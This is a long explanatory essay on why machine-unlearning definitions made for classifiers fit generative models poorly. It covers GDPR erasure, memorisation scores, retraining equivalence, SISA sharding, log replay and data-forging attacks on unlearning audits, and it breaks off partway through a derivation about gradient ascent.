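# Why definitions of unlearning built for classifiers break down for generative models

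## What is a model supposed to forget, and for whom?

Machine unlearning is the branch of machine learning that tries to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) gave the field its name. Cao and Yang mostly had classifiers in mind, such as models that separate spam from ordinary mail or malicious code from harmless code. Researchers and regulators now want unlearning for models that generate text and images, where it is much less clear what unlearning would mean.

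Training takes in a dataset and gives out a list of numbers, the model's parameters. For a neural network the procedure starts from random parameter values and works through the data in small batches, in random order. After each batch it measures the model's error L on that batch and shifts the parameters θ a little in the direction that reduces the error:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta; \text{batch})$$

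where η is a small step size. Because the starting values and the order of batches are random, two runs on the same data end with slightly different parameters, as Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, point out. If A is the training procedure and D the dataset, A(D) is therefore a probability distribution over models, and each run draws one model from it.

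This also explains why nobody can open a model and find a given record inside. Each record shifts many parameters slightly, and each parameter accumulates shifts from many records. The shifts also don't simply add up, because the step that the 500th batch causes depends on where the first 499 left the parameters. Subtracting one record's own step at the end would therefore leave its effect on every later step. In a database, by contrast, deleting one row leaves the other rows as they were. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) lists this contrast first among its reasons why unlearning disappoints the people who hope to build policy on it.

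A classifier gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as cat or dog. Unlearning may change its label for a photograph, but not the list of possible labels. A generative model produces an open-ended sequence or image. A language model, for instance, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. To check what a classifier does with a deleted photograph, you can feed it the photograph and read the label. No single query is enough to check a language model, because it can give a person's birthplace in reply to a direct question, halfway through an invented biography, in French, or as the answer to a quiz clue.

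### Where the demand came from

Cao and Yang observed that data seldom stay where a user put them. Backup systems copy them, analytics software folds them into statistics, and learning algorithms turn them into models whose predictions are also data. They called this network the data's *lineage*. A system that forgets properly would remove both the original data and their lineage, so that all later operations "run as if the data had never existed".

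"Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning" gives three motives for unlearning: privacy, security and usability. On privacy, other researchers had already shown that models leak personal information. Attackers who watched the recommendations on LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing site, had inferred six purchases per user with 90 per cent accuracy for over a million users. A model for setting doses of the drug warfarin revealed patients' genetic markers with an accuracy of up to 75 per cent. On security, an attacker who slips false examples into a malware detector's training data can make it miss malware, and the operator then needs the detector to forget those examples. On usability, a member of the laboratory lent a laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". News about the show kept arriving on the owner's phone, even after he had deleted the search.

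From the start, the beneficiary was a patient in one case, a system's operator in another and an annoyed user in a third. In each case, the thing to delete was a discrete entry that somebody could point to. Retraining without the entry was the obvious remedy, but it was slow, taking over a day for Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript. Cao and Yang cut this to under a second by rewriting learning algorithms to depend on the data only through a few sums, from which a sample can be subtracted. This method does not carry over to large neural networks because they cannot be reduced to a few sums.

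Work on unlearning also had a legal background. By October 2014, Google had removed 171,183 links from its search results under a "right to be forgotten" ruling by the European Union's highest court.

### Does the right to erasure reach a trained model?

Two years later that right had a statute. Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, lets people demand that a *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, erase the data it holds about them. Any of six grounds will do:

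- the data are no longer necessary for their original purpose;
- the person withdraws consent, and no other legal ground remains;
- the person objects to the processing, and no overriding ground justifies it;
- the processing was unlawful;
- another law requires erasure;
- an online service collected the data from a child.

There are exceptions for freedom of expression, legal duties, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims.

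Article 17 covers personal data and does not mention models, so whether it applies to a trained model depends on whether the model holds personal data. Machine-learning papers commonly read the article as covering both the training data and the model, but Bogen and colleagues note that this reading is still very much open to debate. They also think that requiring an entire model to be deleted at one person's request would read the article too broadly, because the model also depends on the data of thousands of other people. In *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad argue that the problem arose because legislators wrote privacy laws for discrete databases, where removing the record was enough to comply. The deletion right in California's Consumer Privacy Act has the same problem.

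The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across Europe, partly answers this question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Ireland's authority had asked whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The board said it does not, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, in mathematical form, and someone may still be able to extract it. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant: that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that queries would produce such data, intentionally or not. National authorities have to assess this case by case, considering all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use.

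Where a developer processed personal data unlawfully, an authority may order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. The authority may also take into account that the developer could retrain the model. The people concerned can ask for deletion under Article 17. Unlearning has a small role, as one of the optional safeguards the board lists. A developer could let people report that a model reproduces their data, and then try unlearning techniques in response. The board's opinion does not specify what erasing data from a set of parameters would involve.

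The EDPB returned to the matter in July 2026. In its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), it concedes that after training, at the current state of the art, "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model". If sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions, appear in a model's output despite precautions, the developer should block them immediately, for example with stronger output filters, and consider unlearning in the longer term. The board writes that algorithms might offer an alternative to filters or retraining if they could ever guarantee the deletion of specific data. Eleven years after Cao and Yang, it still treats such a guarantee as hypothetical. The EDPB invited comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

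In a companion draft on anonymisation, the European Data Protection Board now takes a "relative" view of personal data, according to a law firm's summary, Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under this view, the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on who holds it and what they can realistically do with it. If authorities apply this view to models, the same parameters might fall under the right to erasure if held by a developer who kept the training data, but not if held by a customer who never had it.

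### Copyright and hazardous knowledge

Meanwhile, the word "unlearning" had spread well beyond personal records. Triantafillou and colleagues list targets that include knowledge helpful for building biological, chemical or cyber weapons, the Harry Potter books, particular artistic styles, toxic language, and hidden triggers planted by attackers. Litigation and research both contributed to the interest in unlearning. In *Technologist Roundtable*, a summary of a meeting between researchers and data protection regulators, Gray and Smith (2025) mention the New York Times's lawsuit over articles that ChatGPT had reproduced, and a Google DeepMind experiment that extracted training text from ChatGPT word for word.

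These aims differ in whom they benefit and what the model must forget. A patient wants her own records out, and in principle someone can list them. A publisher may object that a model reproduces its text, or that the developer used the text at all, and a remedy for one complaint may not address the other. Hazardous knowledge has no individual claimant. The aim is to protect the public from anyone who might ask the model for it, regardless of which documents the model learned it from, and nobody could list all of those documents. Bogen and colleagues explain that a developer can drop a specific paper on designing viruses from the dataset, but "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" is a pattern that a model can learn from many texts, even if no single text contains all of it. This is why they distinguish *removal*, which takes away the influence of specified training data, from *suppression*,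 which makes a model or system less likely to output certain content.

The right test also depends on the aim. Gray and Smith report that a method meant to prevent verbatim copying for copyright reasons should be tested for verbatim copying, while a method meant to protect someone's privacy should be tested for whether the model reveals the facts in any wording.

### How much one example contributes

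In classical unlearning, the *forget set* contains the training examples whose influence someone wants to remove, and the *retain set* contains the rest of the training data. The *retrained model* is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, using the same procedure as the original model. Early work on unlearning took this model as its target.

How far the retrained model differs from the original depends on how much the original owed to the forget set. For a single example there is a standard measure, which Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, introduced for classifiers. Let example i consist of an input xᵢ and a label yᵢ. Its *memorisation score* is

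$$\mathrm{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] \; - \; \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Feldman's score is the probability that a model trained on all the data predicts the label an example was given, minus the same probability for a model trained without that example. Both probabilities average over the randomness of training. A photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair" will score close to 1, because a model predicts "chair" only if it was trained on that photograph. An ordinary picture of a cat scores near 0, because a model can learn its label from the other cat pictures. Feldman suggests calling a label memorised when the score exceeds a fixed constant, such as 0.5.

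Feldman argues that accurate learning often requires memorisation, so better training would not necessarily remove it. Real data have a long tail of rare kinds, many of which appear only once in a dataset. From one example, a learner cannot tell an outlier that will never recur from the first instance of a kind that will, so it has to memorise both to get the second right. In a numerical illustration with 50,000 samples and 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i), about 17 per cent of the samples are the only ones of their kind, and a learner that fails to fit them ends up about 7 per cent short of the best achievable accuracy. A rare record therefore tends to have an effect on the model that deleting it would undo, while a common one has hardly any effect of its own.

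In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) applied the score to text. They replaced label accuracy with the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. Retraining once per document would have been impractical, so for each of three text collections they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents, and compared the models trained on a given document with those that were not. One news item in capital letters scored 0.65, and a report about a suspended school pupil scored 0.28. A boilerplate notice about new stock options scored under 0.04, because the web holds many near-copies from which a model can learn the text without that one.

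An invented case makes the consequences easier to follow. Suppose that a language model's training data include four documents bearing on the birthplace of a woman named Mara Lind, with this content:

- **A:** Mara Lind was born in Tromsø.
- **B:** the same statement in other words.
- **C:** Mara Lind was born in the same hospital as her brother.
- **D:** that hospital is in Tromsø.

Suppose someone asks the model where Mara Lind, an invented person, was born. The probability that it answers "Tromsø" depends on what the developer trained it on. The numbers in this example are also invented.

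| Training data | Probability of "Tromsø" |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.9 |
| Everything except A | 0.7 |
| Everything except A and B | 0.4 |
| Everything except A, B, C and D | 0.02 |

If the model has to predict the answer to this question, document A has a memorisation score of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, too low to count as memorised by Feldman's suggested threshold. Yet removing all four documents produces a drop of 0.88, nearly the full 0.9. Single scores don't capture this because the documents can substitute for one another. Even if B's own score were also 0.2, the two scores would add up to 0.4, whereas removing both documents produces a drop of 0.5. The 0.4 that remains after removing A and B comes mostly from C and D, neither of which gives her birthplace on its own.

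Suppose the website that published A wants its page out of the training data. A model that still answers "Tromsø" with probability 0.7 matches what retraining without A would have produced. But if the request comes from Mara Lind, who does not want strangers to learn where she was born, 0.7 is a failure, and 0.4 is not much better. Lowering the probability to 0.02 by retraining would mean finding and removing all four documents, including D, which does not mention her.

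## How did retraining without the data become the standard?

If a training run never touches an example, the resulting model owes nothing to it. This needs no proof, so early researchers took the retrained model as their target and looked for cheaper ways to get there. The strictest form of that target is *exact unlearning*. Let D be the training data, F the forget set, A the training procedure, and U the procedure that turns the original model into the unlearned one. Then U achieves exact unlearning if, for every D and every F,

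$$U(A(D), F, D) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus F)$$

Here D∖F is the retain set, and the sign in the middle means that both sides have the same probability distribution. For any set of possible models, the unlearning procedure must be exactly as likely as retraining to produce a model from that set. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) stated this for the deletion of a single example, and *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gave a nearly identical definition later that year. Many researchers have since relaxed it to approximate equality, within bounds ε and δ. The term *retraining equivalence* covers both the exact and approximate versions.

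The definition compares distributions because training is random. If exact unlearning meant matching one particular retrained model, a second retraining with different random seeds would fail the test too. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that two models trained on different datasets can also end up with the same parameters, so nobody can tell by inspecting a model whether it has forgotten a record. The guarantee applies to the procedure that produced the model, and a user must either trust the operator or rely on someone who audits the code.

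Cao and Yang had set a weaker standard. They measured "completeness" as the share of test inputs for which the unlearned and retrained systems make the same prediction. For a randomised algorithm, they required only that the unlearned system agree with at least one of the systems that retraining could produce. An operator could therefore retrain many times and keep the model closest to the original, so the choice of model would depend on the deleted record even though every candidate was trained without it. Requiring the unlearned and retrained models to have the same distribution rules this out.

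### Subtracting from counts

The standard is easiest to meet when a model consists of counts. Naive Bayes, a classic spam-filtering algorithm, estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail, and combines these rates to classify a new email. If the word "free" occurs in 40 of 100 spam emails and 5 of 100 ordinary ones in the training data, the filter estimates its rate as 40/100 in spam and 5/100 in ordinary mail.

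Now someone asks the operator to delete a spam email that contains "free". The operator subtracts one from each count and gets 39/99, or about 0.394. Recounting the other 199 emails would also give 39/99, since 39 of the 99 remaining spam emails contain "free". Either way, the share of spam in the whole collection goes from 100/200 to 99/199. Neither method involves randomness, so each distribution contains only one model, and exact unlearning means getting the same numbers.

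Cao and Yang's method of subtracting a deleted example from stored sums also works for other algorithms that can list their sums in advance. But many algorithms compute sums that depend on earlier adjustments to the model. For these, Cao and Yang subtract the example's contribution from the final sums and let the algorithm resume until it settles again. With PJScan, a detector of malicious PDF files, this took 2.4 rounds on average, against 42 for retraining. If the algorithm can settle on only one model, the result is the same as retraining. If it can settle on several, Cao and Yang can show only that retraining *might* have produced the same one, so they need their looser notion of completeness. Bourtoule and colleagues object that for deep neural networks, which go through many rounds, the result can drift arbitrarily far from the retrained model.

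### Clusters that rarely move

Ginart and colleagues open with an email from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million people. The email told researchers that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used. They observe that, for any learning algorithm, such a request can be met by retraining without the data, but how to do this quickly was an open problem.

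"Making AI Forget You" studied deletion in k-means, an algorithm that sorts data points into k clusters. K-means picks k starting centres at random, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. The paper's first variant, Q-k-means, also rounds the centres to a grid each time it moves them, shifting the grid by a random amount. It stores the centres before and after rounding, the shift and the cluster sizes. When a deletion request arrives, it checks whether any rounded centre would have been different without that point.

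Deleting one point usually changes none of the rounded cluster centres. In a cluster of 10,000 points on a line from 0 to 1, removing one point moves the average by at most about 0.0001. If the grid spacing is 0.01, the chance that the average crosses a rounding boundary is at most about 1 in 100. If no rounded centre changes, the algorithm only updates its stored records. If one does, or if the deleted point was a starting centre, the algorithm retrains from scratch. Most deletions therefore leave the published model unchanged. They still count as exact, because training without the point, given the same random choices, would have produced the same centres.

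The second variant, DC-k-means, randomly splits the points into groups, clusters each group separately, and then clusters the resulting centres. Deleting a point means redoing only that point's group and the final step. Both variants gain speed but produce worse clusters. On the smallest of six datasets, the total squared distance from points to centres was 16 per cent higher for Q-k-means than for ordinary k-means, and 44 per cent higher for DC-k-means. On the other five, neither variant was more than 12 per cent worse.

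### Dividing a neural network into shards

Bourtoule and colleagues carried the idea of independent groups over to neural networks. Their method, SISA, is short for "sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated":

1. Divide the training data at random into S *shards*, with each example in exactly one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
3. Within each shard, add the data in R successive *slices*, and save the model's parameters before each new slice.
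4. To classify an input, let all S models vote.

To delete an example, the operator finds its shard and slice, removes the example, loads the parameters saved before that slice and retrains the shard's model from there. The other models were not trained on the example, so they stay as they are.

With S shards of R slices each, the best possible speed-up for a single request is (R+1)S/2. For 20 shards of 50 slices, that is 510 times, but only if the example is in the last slice of its shard. On average, slicing speeds up retraining by at most 1.5 times, so the expected speed-up is no more than about 30 times. The measured gains were much smaller because requests came in batches, and each batch affected many shards. Eight random requests fall in between six and seven of 20 shards on average, and 39 requests fall in about 17. SISA was 4.63 times as fast as retraining for 8 requests on a dataset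 of purchases, 2.45 times for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers, and 1.36 times for 39 requests on ImageNet, a collection of over a million images in 1,000 classes.

| Method | Stores | Recomputes after a deletion | Speed-up over retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation form | A few sums over the data | The sums, then the model | 1 to 95,000 times |
| Q-k-means | Centres, grid shifts and cluster sizes at each step | Usually no centres, occasionally everything | 2 to 584 times |
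| DC-k-means | The centres of each group | One group and the final step | 13 to 71 times |
| SISA | Each model's parameters before each slice | The affected models, from the affected slice on | 1.36 to 4.63 times |

SISA also lowers accuracy, because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. The loss was under 2 percentage points on the two simpler tasks, but on ImageNet the share of images whose correct label was among the top five guesses fell by over 19 points. Starting all the models from one base model, already trained on public data, closed most of the gap in a similar test. That remedy works only if nobody asks for deletions from the base model's training data, which for a language model would be nearly all the text it was trained on.

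The vote is another obstacle. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023), which studies models that answer queries about data tables or generate artificial tables, had to replace the vote for most of its tasks. For generation, it had each model produce its own samples, then combined them into one dataset. This makes sense for a table, where each row stands alone, but combining paragraphs from 20 models would not produce a coherent essay.

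SISA is exact only relative to retraining with SISA, which produces another set of 20 voting networks rather than the single network that most developers would have trained. Q-k-means and DC-k-means are likewise exact relative to their own modified versions of k-means. In each case, the operator has to choose a training procedure that makes deletion easy before anyone requests a deletion. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* calls such methods "structural removal" because people could take "exact unlearning" to mean that a method can perfectly unlearn anything.

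According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA's guarantee of exactness also assumes that deletion requests do not depend on the models the operator has published. Ginart and colleagues give an example for DC-k-means, in which an attacker who can read the system's internal state could keep deleting points from the first group. That group would shrink while the others stayed the same size, whereas retraining would spread the remaining points evenly across the groups. The two distributions would then differ, even though the operator had carried out every deletion correctly.

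### Why the standard suits classifiers

Retraining equivalence is a natural standard for a spam filter because five assumptions hold, or nearly hold:

- **Records are separable.** The operator can remove one email and leave the rest of the dataset as it was. SISA relies on this when it assigns each example to a single shard, since a copy in another shard would survive the deletion.
- **Each record belongs to one person.** Ginart and colleagues state that they assume one data point per request, and leave more complicated relationships between users and data to future work. Even an email stretches this a little, as it has both a sender and a recipient.
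- **Order does not matter.** A count comes out the same whichever email you start with. In a neural network the order of examples affects the outcome, and the definition deals with this by treating order as part of the randomness of training.
- **Retraining is affordable**, at least now and then. Q-k-means falls back on it whenever a rounded centre would have changed.
- **The owner can name the record.** Ginart and colleagues' deletion procedure takes the example's position in the dataset as an input. How anyone finds that position is outside the definition.

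Mara Lind's request fits several of these poorly. Document C is as much about her brother as about her, and she would have to know that document D exists before she could ask for its removal.

### The deleted email is still spam

A model can meet the standard of retraining equivalence and still classify the deleted example correctly, though people often expect it to get the example wrong. Suppose that "free" was the only word in the deleted email that affects the filter's classification. Before the deletion, the filter put the odds of spam at 40 to 5, or 8 to 1. Afterwards they are 39 to 5, or 7.8 to 1. The filter still classifies the email as spam, and so would a filter that had never seen it, because 39 other spam emails also contain "free".

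Triantafillou and colleagues describe the target of unlearning as the *additional* knowledge about the forget set that the model has only because it trained on that data. If the retrained model classifies an example correctly, the unlearned model should too. An operator who forced the filter to label the deleted email as ordinary mail would create a model that retraining could not produce, and anyone who noticed the odd label might guess that something had happened to that email.

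For other examples, such as the cat photograph mislabelled "chair", the model should disagree with the label after unlearning, which counts as an error. The error rate on the forget set should match the retrained model's, which might be 2 per cent or 90 per cent. Without a retrained model, or a good estimate of how one would behave, we can tell little from the error rate about whether unlearning worked.

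The standard does not guarantee privacy for the people whose data remains, either. Ginart and colleagues note that even a procedure that published its entire dataset could support exact deletion, because after a request it would publish the dataset without the deleted record. Researchers often call retraining the "gold standard" of unlearning, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* keeps the phrase in quotation marks because a retrained model may still contain or produce what someone wanted removed.

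### Can a standard hold if nobody can meet it?

Retraining a spam filter takes minutes or hours, but retraining a frontier model, one of the most capable language models, after every deletion request is infeasible. Developers could collect requests and retrain periodically, but each run would still be very expensive. Some developers may also no longer have the original training pipeline or adequate records of where their data came from. It seems odd to define unlearning by comparison with a model that nobody will make. A critic might prefer a test that people can run, such as checking whether the model still reveals the content when asked.

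Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, consider this objection and reply that a definition is one thing and its feasibility another. They want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for retraining equivalence. Exact unlearning, they concede, is rarely attainable for large models, but adopting an easier goal under the same name would not remove the difficulty. It would only obscure which guarantee a developer is offering. A developer who cannot retrain has two honest options. One is to claim something else, for example that the model does not disclose certain content. The other is to compare the unlearned model with a stand-in for the retrained one, and to state what the stand-in does and does not approximate. They suggest three:

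- a model for which the developer has repeated only the later training stage that used the forget set;
- a smaller model, retrained in full;
- the last saved version from before the forget set entered training.

Retraining without the data can define successful unlearning even when it is impractical to do. Ginart and colleagues compare it to the one-time pad, a cipher that is perfectly secret but needs a key as long as the message. Cryptographers rarely use the one-time pad, but they can still define perfect secrecy and say how far a practical cipher falls short of it.

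The reply is weaker as practical advice, because the stand-ins are not equally good. If the forget set came in during *fine-tuning*, a short later stage of training on a smaller dataset, repeating that stage without it takes relatively little compute and closely approximates the real reference. If the forget set is spread through the original web data, there may be no saved version of the model that predates it. Retraining a smaller model shows only how a smaller model would behave without the data, and applying the result to the large one requires a further argument about how the effects of data change with scale. The standard is therefore hardest to check for web data, which publishers and private individuals are most likely to ask about.

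### Replaying a logged training run

A developer who prepares before training can get much closer. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025, revised 2026) treats training as a program that can be run again. During the original run, the system logs the random seed, the step size, the points at which the parameters changed, and which examples went into each small batch and in what order. It also saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model and the optimiser. The optimiser keeps running averages of past steps and uses them to compute the next one.

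To delete some examples, the developer loads the latest checkpoint from before their first use and replays the log from there. A dummy text with zero weight replaces each deleted example in its batch and adds nothing to the error. The developer has to sum the errors in a batch rather than average them, because otherwise removing one example would change the weight of the others. Since the log fixes every random choice, the replay can produce only one model instead of a distribution of possible models, so comparing parameters one by one makes sense again.

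Abdullah X compared each replay with a separate reference run that blanked out the same examples. For Pythia 2.8B, an openly available language model, the request covered a random 5 per cent of the data (1,013 of 20,256 examples). All 2,775,208,960 parameters and the optimiser's state matched exactly. The result was also exact for Llama 3.2 1B after the deletion of 400 of 4,000 examples about fictitious authors. The replay and the reference run share much of their code, so a bug in the shared part could have gone unnoticed. The replay also doesn't match a fresh run that packs the remaining examples into new batches, because that run ends with different parameters.

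Replay saved almost no time on Pythia 2.8B, taking 3,136 seconds compared with 3,183 for the original run. If m deleted examples lie at random positions in a single pass through the data, the developer can expect to replay about m/(m+1) of the run, which is half for one example, 95 per cent for 20 and 99.9 per cent for 1,013. Replay saves more time when all the deleted examples came late in the run. In a test on a smaller Pythia model, a request to delete 1 per cent of the data, all from late in the run, required replaying only 41 per cent of the steps. The log needs little storage, at about 4 megabytes for Pythia 2.8B, compared with 11 gigabytes for one checkpoint.

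All these runs used a single graphics processor with fixed software. Developers train frontier models on many thousands of processors at once, which makes the order of operations much harder to reproduce. The runs also started from Pythia and Llama models that others had already trained. Replay could delete examples only from the additional training, because nobody had kept the necessary log of the original training.

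## Does the training data settle which model deletion should produce?

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a training log cannot prove that a model was not influenced by a deleted record. Even if the record is absent from the log and an auditor who recomputes every step arrives at the same model, the developer could have trained on the record and edited the log afterwards. A more recent result creates the opposite difficulty for retraining equivalence. When models are trained on the same data in different orders, a common type of unlearning method may be unable to bring them to the same result.

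### One model from many datasets

Each training step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. For example, suppose a clinic's model has a single parameter θ, which estimates the average age of its patients. The model's error on a patient aged x is (θ − x)²/2, so the gradient is θ − x, and each step moves θ towards the average age in the batch. A batch with patients aged 20 and 60 has an average age of 40, and so does a batch with patients aged 30 and 50, so both cause the same step whatever the value of θ. If the 60-year-old asks for deletion, the clinic can replace the first batch with the second in its training log and leave the model unchanged. The edited log describes a training run that would have produced this model without the 60-year-old's record.

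Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. Let w_t be the parameters before step t, and let g be the rule that computes the next parameters from a batch. A forger keeps all the logged parameters and looks for replacement batches B̃_t, free of the deleted record, such that

$$\lVert w_{t+1} - g(w_t, \tilde{B}_t) \rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every step } t$$

The tolerance ε allows for rounding error, since two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different sums.

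At the time, several research groups judged unlearning successful if the parameters were close to those of a model retrained without the data. A developer who can forge the training log passes that test without changing the parameters, because training without the record could have produced them. The same parameters then count as both trained and not trained on that record. Thudi and colleagues compare the model to a Lego castle built from borrowed bricks. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants his back, the builder can return the other friend's spare and leave the castle intact. In this analogy, forging is painting a brick to pass for someone else's.

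Larger batches make forging easier. Let σ² be the total variance of the update from a single random example. The average over b examples has variance σ²/b, so by Chebyshev's inequality a batch's update lies at least ε from the overall mean with probability at most σ²/(bε²). If two batches' updates both lie within ε of the mean, they are within 2ε of each other. With σ² = 1, ε = 0.1 and batches of 1,000, each update lies within ε of the mean with probability at least 0.9, so the updates from two independent batches both do with probability at least 0.81. This probability approaches 1 as b grows. This assumes that both datasets are random samples from the same source and that the developer can choose the batch size.

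Thudi and colleagues tried forging on LeNet5, a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. To replace a batch containing the deleted image, they drew many random batches from the other images, computed the training step for each, and kept the batch whose step came closest to the logged parameters. With batches of 1,000 images, the error was only about 10⁻⁶. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they drew all the replacements from a pool of 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset. Swapping individual images afterwards reduced the error only slightly.

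Thudi and colleagues conclude, much as Bourtoule and colleagues did, that unlearning is well defined only as a claim about the algorithm someone ran. Verifiable computation, which proves that a given calculation was run on given data, is a promising tool for auditing such a claim. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a framework of this type based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement about data without revealing the data. Thudi and colleagues warn that verifiable computation is not enough by itself, since a developer could correctly run the calculation on a forged batch. The auditor would also need some control over where the data came from.

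Retraining equivalence, as defined in the previous section, compares probability distributions, so a developer can't satisfy it just by leaving the model alone. The unchanged model is a draw from A(D), which generally differs from A(D∖F) even if both could have produced this particular model. Thudi and colleagues reply that a developer could make the distributions match too, by sampling some batches more often than others. But that changes the training procedure, and the definition holds A fixed. Forging is still a problem for anyone trying to certify unlearning from the finished parameters, or from a log that the developer could have rewritten.

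### How hard is forging in practice?

A perfect forgery of LeNet5 has to match all 61,706 of its parameters, while the clinic's model had only one. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no exact forgery exists at a given step, and an auditor can check them efficiently. The conditions held at every checkpoint tested, including ones that Thudi and colleagues' method would have classed as forgeable. Baluta's *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) lists 55 such checkpoints from three small image classifiers.

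The two sides disagree mainly about ε, the error allowed at each step. Thudi and colleagues allow a small one, but their critics allow none because small errors grow. Baluta found that differences of 10⁻¹⁴, caused only by adding numbers in a different order, made models diverge within five passes through the data.

But zero tolerance would also catch honest developers. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that an auditor without the original hardware often cannot reproduce a step exactly. They measured how large honest errors are and whether forgeries can pass as honest errors. They recomputed the logged steps of four small networks, trained on tables, images and text. At standard 32-bit precision, the honest errors were at most about 10⁻⁶ on the original type of hardware.

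When an attacker had to replace every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error. With bfloat16, a coarser number format that speeds up training, it was still 100 times as large. Replacing just one example in a large batch is easier, because the other examples dilute the difference. The error then ranged from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times the honest error, and with bfloat16 it was sometimes no larger. Forging was hardest when the model's loss on the example was still high, as it often is early in training, because the example's gradient is then large and a similar one is hard to find. A forger must replace the deleted example in every pass through the data, and a large error in any one of those steps can reveal the forgery.

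The auditor still has to choose how much error to accept. Recomputing a LeNet5 step on the same type of graphics processor gave errors of around 10⁻⁸, but on a different type they reached 10⁻⁶ in one setting. With a threshold of 10⁻⁸, the auditor may reject a genuine log, but a looser threshold leaves more room for forgery.

These attacks all draw their replacements from real training examples. A forger could instead invent examples to fit. For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues prove that no two different single examples have the same gradient. For larger batches, however, infinitely many exact forgeries exist whenever

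$$d\,b > d_1(d + b)$$

where d is the number of input features, b the batch size and d₁ the width of the network's first hidden layer. The left side counts the numbers that a forger can adjust, and the right side counts the equations that those numbers must satisfy. For 32 digit images of 784 pixels each and a hidden layer of 8 units, there are 25,088 numbers and 6,528 equations. The difficulty is that the solutions can take any real values, while genuine pixels take only 256. Nobody knows an efficient way to find a solution that is also a valid image, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that it may be computationally infeasible.

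*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) estimates how rare successful replacements are. Under fairly mild assumptions, the volume of data points that reproduce a given gradient to within ε shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where r < d depends on the model. In a linear regression with 100 features, r is 2, so making ε ten times smaller makes this bound 10⁴⁹ times smaller. Dixit and colleagues infer that a forger would need highly unusual data, which statistical tests could pick out. A forger who used ordinary examples instead would tend to leave visible errors.

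That helps an auditor who holds the log, but a patient or a publisher usually sees only the model. Suliman and colleagues acknowledge that recomputing every step may also be impossible for a large language model trained on web-scale data; the largest network they tested had under six million parameters. Text might be easier to forge than images of digits, because the web contains many near-copies. In the invented case of Mara Lind, replacing document A with document B in a batch would presumably cause a very similar step, since both give her birthplace.

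### Many models from one dataset

Developers usually train language models in stages: first on a huge collection of text, then on examples of following instructions, then on examples of refusing dangerous requests, and so on. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) study how the order of these stages affects unlearning by *local* methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. Developers like these methods because the compute they need does not depend on the size of the retain set. The simplest is *gradient ascent*, which reverses the sign of the training update so that each step makes the model worse on the forget set.

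For their theorem, Yu and colleagues use linear regression. In each stage, with inputs X and labels y, training picks the parameters θ that minimise

$$\lVert X\theta - y \rVert^2 + \mu \lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{prev}} \rVert^2$$

The second term, a ridge penalty of strength μ, keeps the parameters near θ_prev, their values from the previous stage. Two models trained on datasets A and B in opposite orders differ with probability 1 if the data come from continuous distributions.

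Both models then go through gradient ascent on the same forget set, which has k examples with inputs X_U and labels y_U. With step size η, each step is

$$\theta_t = (I + M)\,\theta_{t-1} - \frac{2\eta}{k} X_U^\top y_U, \qquad M = \frac{2\eta}{k} X_U^\top X_U$$

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged.

Write this equation once for each model and subtract one from the other. The labels cancel because they are the same in both, which leaves a simple rule for the gap Δθ between the models:

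$$\Delta\theta_t = (I + M)^t \, \Delta\theta_0$$

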